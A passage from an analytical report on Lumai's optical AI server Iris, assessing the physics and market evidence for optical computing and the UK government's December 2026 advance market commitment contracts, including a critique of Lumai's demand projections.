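LightOn left optical hardware for generative AI. Daudet explains that after OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, the team wanted to know whether its processor could speed up such training. To find out, the team first had to learn how to train language models on GPUs, and it discovered that customers would pay for that skill immediately. LightOn (2024) dates its focus on generative AI to 2020, so it announced its world first in Jean Zay after that focus had already shifted. Being first in a data centre evidently didn't bring LightOn enough customers to keep it in optical hardware.

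### Whether optical computing is premature

Patel and Singh conclude from this pattern that optical computing for the most advanced language models is still at the research stage. They give physical as well as commercial reasons. The physical ones include noise, the energy used in conversion, and the difficulty of fitting enough weights onto a photonic chip. They also argue that without a practical optical memory, even a perfect optical multiplier would have to wait for electronic memory.

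Investment in optical links is weaker evidence than the physics. Lumilens raised more than $700 million for optical links in August (Dina, 2026, *Lumilens leaves stealth at $5.5bn to fix AI's wiring problem*), and Salience Labs raised $125 million for optical switches in October (Wheatley, 2026, *Salience Labs raises $125M*). Lumai's 2025 round was just over $10 million. But investors tend to prefer products that customers already want, and a company can sensibly sell links first even if it expects optical computing to succeed later.

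Lumai answers that free-space optics avoids the limits of photonic chips. It does not seem to have published a point-by-point comparison. In the November release, it argues that using beams in three-dimensional space and passive parts such as lenses makes the computation's energy use negligible, and that this energy use barely rises as performance grows.

The argument is strongest on size. Lightelligence's 128 × 128 chip holds 16,384 weights, and Iris's display holds 256 times as many. With the converter and on-chip memory energies used earlier, a 128-wide engine needs about 160 femtojoules per multiply-add, more than twice the lowest estimate for a GPU, while a 2,048-wide engine needs about 10. The companies that turned to links may therefore have been right about their own chips, but their conclusion may not apply to Iris.

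But free-space optics still needs conversion and electronic memory, and Iris's display also has to keep changing its weights, which LightOn avoided by using a fixed matrix. LightOn is an awkward precedent for Lumai because it found a better business elsewhere even though its free-space processor was far larger than any photonic chip. The comparison is not entirely fair, since Lumai, unlike LightOn, can let customers use their own weights.

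### What the installations show about reliability and demand

The network installations show that lasers and detectors can work in data centres in very large numbers. Iris uses similar parts, but a slight dimming of the light, which a data link would tolerate, would cause errors in Iris's results until the server recalibrated.

Laser failures also matter more in Iris than in optical links. Nvidia's switches have 18 removable external light sources, presumably because lasers wear out sooner than the rest of the switch. Ward-Foxton reported that Iris has 1,024 lasers. If 1% of them failed each year (an illustrative rate), a server would lose about ten a year, and each failure would remove an input from the calculation unless the server had spare lasers or could work around the gap. Optical links also provide no evidence about whether Iris's lenses and display stay aligned.

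Earlier optical processors should be a better guide, but their owners have published little about their reliability. Q.ANT's machines have been at Leibniz since July 2025, and neither the company nor the centre seems to have released figures on breakdowns or recalibration. The second generation arrived after eight months, so no single machine has a long record. Such figures would apply only partly to Iris, because light inside Q.ANT's chips can't go out of alignment the way a beam between lenses can.

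Most known installations of optical processors have received public funding. French research bodies ran the Jean Zay pilot, and the German federal and Bavarian governments supported the work at Leibniz. Germany's research ministry is also paying about €4.3 million for a test system with Q.ANT hardware in Karlsruhe, according to the city's technology institute (KIT, 2026). Research centres buy such machines partly to find out whether they are useful, so their orders show curiosity more than satisfaction with the hardware. Repeat orders from companies paying full price would be much better evidence of demand, and Lumai has not announced any.

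## The British government's case for buying new AI hardware early

The British government is buying Iris servers mainly to help a British company bring them to market. Its reasons for wanting efficient hardware from British suppliers are sensible, but they would apply to any good British chip, so they are not evidence that Iris works. Lumai estimates that one AI laboratory would need $100 trillion of conventional hardware. That is far above any spending plan OpenAI has announced, and the estimate probably doesn't account for future improvements in chips and software.

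### How an advance market commitment works

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that its makers have not yet finished or found other customers for. The promise makes it easier for them to raise money.

Suppose a start-up needs £20 million to finish a server and would earn £40 million if the server works and somebody buys it. All the figures are invented:

| | Chance that it works | Chance of finding a buyer | Expected earnings |
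|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 80% | 50% | £16 million |
| Commitment | 80% | 100% | £32 million |
| Commitment, but a less proven technology | 30% | 100% | £12 million |

Only the second case justifies spending £20 million. The commitment removes the risk that nobody will buy the server, but the server can still fail. If the state pays even then, taxpayers carry that risk too.

The government calls its commitment the "first of its kind", which can be true only in a narrow sense, such as for AI hardware. In 2009 Britain joined other governments and the Gates Foundation in promising $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers earned the money only by supplying vaccines that met a set standard.

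### The December 2026 contracts

On 6 December 2026 the government announced contracts worth £146.8 million for three British hardware companies, Lumai, Fractile and OLIX. Daws (2026) reports in *UK backs three AI chip firms with major contracts* that the state will buy their hardware before its wider release. The machines will go into the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which serves universities, small companies and public-sector researchers.

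Lumai's share of the money is not public. EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026) reports that the government did not say how the money is split between the companies or give a delivery timetable. The government also does not seem to have published performance conditions, so it is unclear whether Lumai has to prove its energy claims before it gets paid.

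The contract probably matters more to Lumai than to Fractile or OLIX. Even a tenth of the total, £14.7 million, would be more than Lumai raised in its 2025 funding round. Fractile raised over £500 million in November 2026 at a valuation of more than £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). OLIX announced a nine-figure round in August.

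The only public date is for the computer that will house the machines. DSIT's *Expression of interest AIRR heterogeneous supercomputer host site selection*, a notice from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, sets out two phases:

| | Start | Hardware | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Early 2028 | Includes the machines from the advance market commitment | Up to 10 megawatts |
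| Phase 2 | Financial year 2029–30 | Adds more inference hardware | 20–30 megawatts |

Iris Aura is due a few months after phase 1 begins, so researchers will probably get Iris Nova first, unless Aura is early or the government accepts a later delivery.

### The UK AI Hardware Plan

The commitment is part of the UK AI Hardware Plan, which the government published on 8 June 2026 with a budget of over £1.1 billion in public and private money. The main items add up to roughly that amount:

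| Item | Budget |
|---|---|
| New supercomputer for the AIRR | £750 million |
| Venture fund for hardware companies | Up to £150 million |
| Innovation, including the extra money for the Scaling Inference Lab | £120 million |
| Skills | £80 million |
| Research on hardware security | £18 million |
| **Total** | **£1,118 million** |

The supercomputer will combine several types of chip. The government set aside £400 million of its budget for specialised chips. Of this, £150 million was meant for the advance market commitment, up from an earlier £100 million, and the other £250 million will go to a later round of buying. Lumai could compete for that money by offering Aura or Iris Tetra, which is due in 2029.

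The government planned to award the first contracts in the summer but awarded them in December. The contracts totalled £3.2 million less than the budget, and EconoTimes found no official explanation for the difference. The UK Government website now labels the plan as a publication of the 2024–2026 Starmer government. Britain changed government between the plan and the awards, so the new government chose to keep the commitment.

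### Limited power, foreign chips and rising demand

The first argument for buying early is that electricity is limited. Gavin Ferris, who heads CommonAI, says in the November release that Britain has to build up its AI computing "within the power it has". The AIRR will face the same limit on a small scale, because phase 1 can use at most 10 megawatts. If Iris is as efficient as Lumai says, it would let those 10 megawatts handle 1.8 times as many requests in the earlier example where prefill took half of the energy.

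Ministers also want Britain to depend less on foreign suppliers. In its hardware plan, the UK Government warns that a few large companies dominate the supply of AI hardware and that geopolitical competition is getting worse. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* concludes that anyone who rents AI from abroad has to accept that "someone else holds the off switch". It describes British firms that had started to build on a leading AI model and lost access to it overnight because of a decision in another country.

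Those firms lost access to a model, so British chips would not have helped them. The risk with chips is that a foreign government could block future sales, though it can't easily switch off GPUs that a British data centre already owns. British-designed hardware would give the country an alternative if sales stopped.

Iris would only partly reduce this dependence. The chips that do the decode would most likely be American GPUs, and Nova uses an FPGA, a type of chip that mostly comes from American companies. The government acknowledges in the plan that a few places make the most advanced chips, and it aims for "strategic leverage" instead of self-sufficiency. Lumai would give Britain some of that leverage if foreign customers needed its products, but it would first have to become much larger.

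Rising demand supports the government's case partly because it could bring jobs and exports. The government says the AI chip industry is growing by an average of 30% a year, and it expects the contracts to create more than 450 jobs. Spread over 450 jobs, £146.8 million is about £326,000 each, which would be expensive if jobs were the only benefit. The government also gets the hardware, and possibly a successful export industry.

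### Where the $100 trillion and 1,000 gigawatts come from

Lumai claims much greater demand, using the November release's figures of $100 trillion and more than 1,000 gigawatts for a single laboratory.

The figures appeared in at least three of Lumai's blog posts before that. On 9 June Lumai attributed the underlying ambition to "leading AI labs", which it said were projecting a 1,000-fold increase in "effective compute" over five years. Guo (2026), in *Light Always Wins*, and Burr (2026), in *Even OpenAI Is Pointing to Optical Computing. We've Already Built It*, attributed it to frontier AI companies, again in the plural. By November the same totals applied to "even just one leading AI lab". Like the release, the posts give no source for the figures. Burr lists only one source, which covers remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

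The simplest way to get both totals is to start with 1 gigawatt of computing that costs $100 billion and multiply by 1,000. One gigawatt is plausible for one large laboratory but too low for all of them together, so the November wording may be closer to the original calculation.

If Lumai did calculate the totals this way, it assumed that neither chips nor software would improve for five years. Effective compute normally counts better software as well as more hardware. If software became three times as efficient every year (an illustrative rate), it would be 243 times as efficient after five years. The laboratory would then need only about four times as much hardware, and the power requirement would fall from 1,000 gigawatts to about 4. Better chips alone would reduce it to about 190 gigawatts at the rate that Anderson and colleagues cite, a tenfold improvement every seven years.

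Four gigawatts is too low as a forecast, because OpenAI plans to build much more. In October 2025 it announced plans for 30 gigawatts worth $1.4 trillion, according to The Express Tribune's *Trillion-dollar vision for AI age* (2025). It has since leased a single 10-gigawatt campus, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*. The company also raised its estimate of its computing bill between February and July, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). Altman wants to build a "factory" that adds a gigawatt every week, but calls it extremely difficult, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the literal key*.

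| | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lumai's figures for one laboratory | Over 1,000 GW | $100 trillion |
| Altman's gigawatt a week, if it ran for five years | 260 GW | Not stated |
| OpenAI's plans, October 2025 | 30 GW | $1.4 trillion |
| OpenAI's estimate, July 2026 | Not stated | $856 billion |

Lumai's power figure is over 30 times the one in OpenAI's 2025 plan, and its cost figure of $100 trillion is about 70 times OpenAI's. Together, Lumai's figures work out to $100 billion per gigawatt, about twice what OpenAI expected to pay. Spending $100 trillion over five years would take about a sixth of the world's economic output each year.

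Official projections are lower still. The International Energy Agency's 2025 report *Energy and AI* projected that the world's data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, more than double the 415 or so they used in 2024. The increase is equivalent to an average of about 60 gigawatts, so Lumai's figure for one laboratory is about 17 times as large. The projection may now be too low, since companies have greatly increased their spending on AI since the report, but probably not by nearly that much.

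Lumai could reply that companies plan for less because they know they can't get more. Guo himself says neither total is achievable. In that case, the figures describe what a laboratory might want if its technology stopped improving, not a forecast. The British government's case doesn't depend on them, because efficient hardware would be useful even if demand only doubled.

### Choosing winners before the tests

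Hardly anyone seems to have criticised these contracts in public, but a standard objection to industrial policy applies to them. Some economists argue that governments are bad at choosing which companies to back, because officials risk other people's money, know less about the technology than specialist investors, and come under pressure to favour national companies.

The order of events strengthens the objection in Lumai's case. In its plan, the government describes a four-stage path: "develop", "demonstrate", "deploy" and "scale". The Scaling Inference Lab belongs to the second stage and the AIRR to the third. Lumai reached the third stage, apparently before the second had produced any results.

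The government argues that a company may never be able to prove its hardware works if buyers wait for proof first. In the plan, it says many British firms will struggle to get beyond a prototype without credible early customers, especially where established suppliers dominate the market. According to a government notice about buying from AI start-ups, which appears in Stotles' *Request for Information*, state contracts bring companies revenue and credibility and help them attract private investment.

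This answer works better for Lumai than for Fractile, which had just raised over £500 million from investors who evidently didn't need the state to go first. Buying from three companies also means the government doesn't have to guess which one will succeed. The Lab would have about a year to report before phase 1 starts, and the government could act on poor results if the contracts let it cancel or reduce an order. Such a clause would answer most of the objection, but nobody outside the deal seems to know whether the contracts include one.

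The government's Sovereign AI fund has invested in Fractile and OLIX, so the government is buying from companies it partly owns. It has no known stake in Lumai, but it is helping to pay for the Lab that will test Lumai's servers.

### Whether conventional computing should come first

Another objection is that British researchers need more ordinary computing now. At an illustrative £40,000 for each GPU and its share of a server, £146.8 million would buy about 3,700 GPUs, which would run existing software immediately. Researchers won't have access to the new hardware until 2028, and the full supercomputer will take longer. Stan (2026) pointed out in June that it was four years away, in *UK commits £1.3bn to AI hardware, skills, and justice reform*.

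But the government is buying conventional computing too. DSIT planned a contract for up to £250 million of cloud computing for the AIRR, including VAT, to run from June 2026 until March 2029. Most AI computing in the cloud runs on GPUs, so this contract alone should give researchers more conventional capacity than the advance market commitment would have. Britain already has public AI supercomputers, such as Isambard-AI in Bristol. The commitment still uses money that could have bought more GPUs, but it is only a fifth of the new supercomputer's budget. The lack of published test results is the more serious objection.

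### How much the order reveals about Iris

A government can sensibly buy a machine that it expects to fail. Suppose some servers cost £15 million. They would replace £20 million of GPUs if they work and be worthless if they don't. A bank that only wants cheap computing should buy them if it thinks they have more than a 75% chance of working. A government might value a successful British supplier at another £30 million. Success would then be worth £50 million to it, so a chance of just over 30% would be enough.

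The order therefore suggests that officials think Iris has a reasonable chance, and perhaps that Lumai showed them unpublished data. It doesn't show how many watts Nova draws or how accurate its answers are. Performance conditions would make the order more informative. If Lumai had agreed to be paid only for servers that use a tenth of a GPU's energy on prefill, the agreement would show that Lumai was confident in its figures, and payment would be evidence that the servers had met them.

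If the £250 million round takes place after researchers have used Iris in phase 1, the government can compare the servers with the GPUs beside them before it decides whether to buy more.
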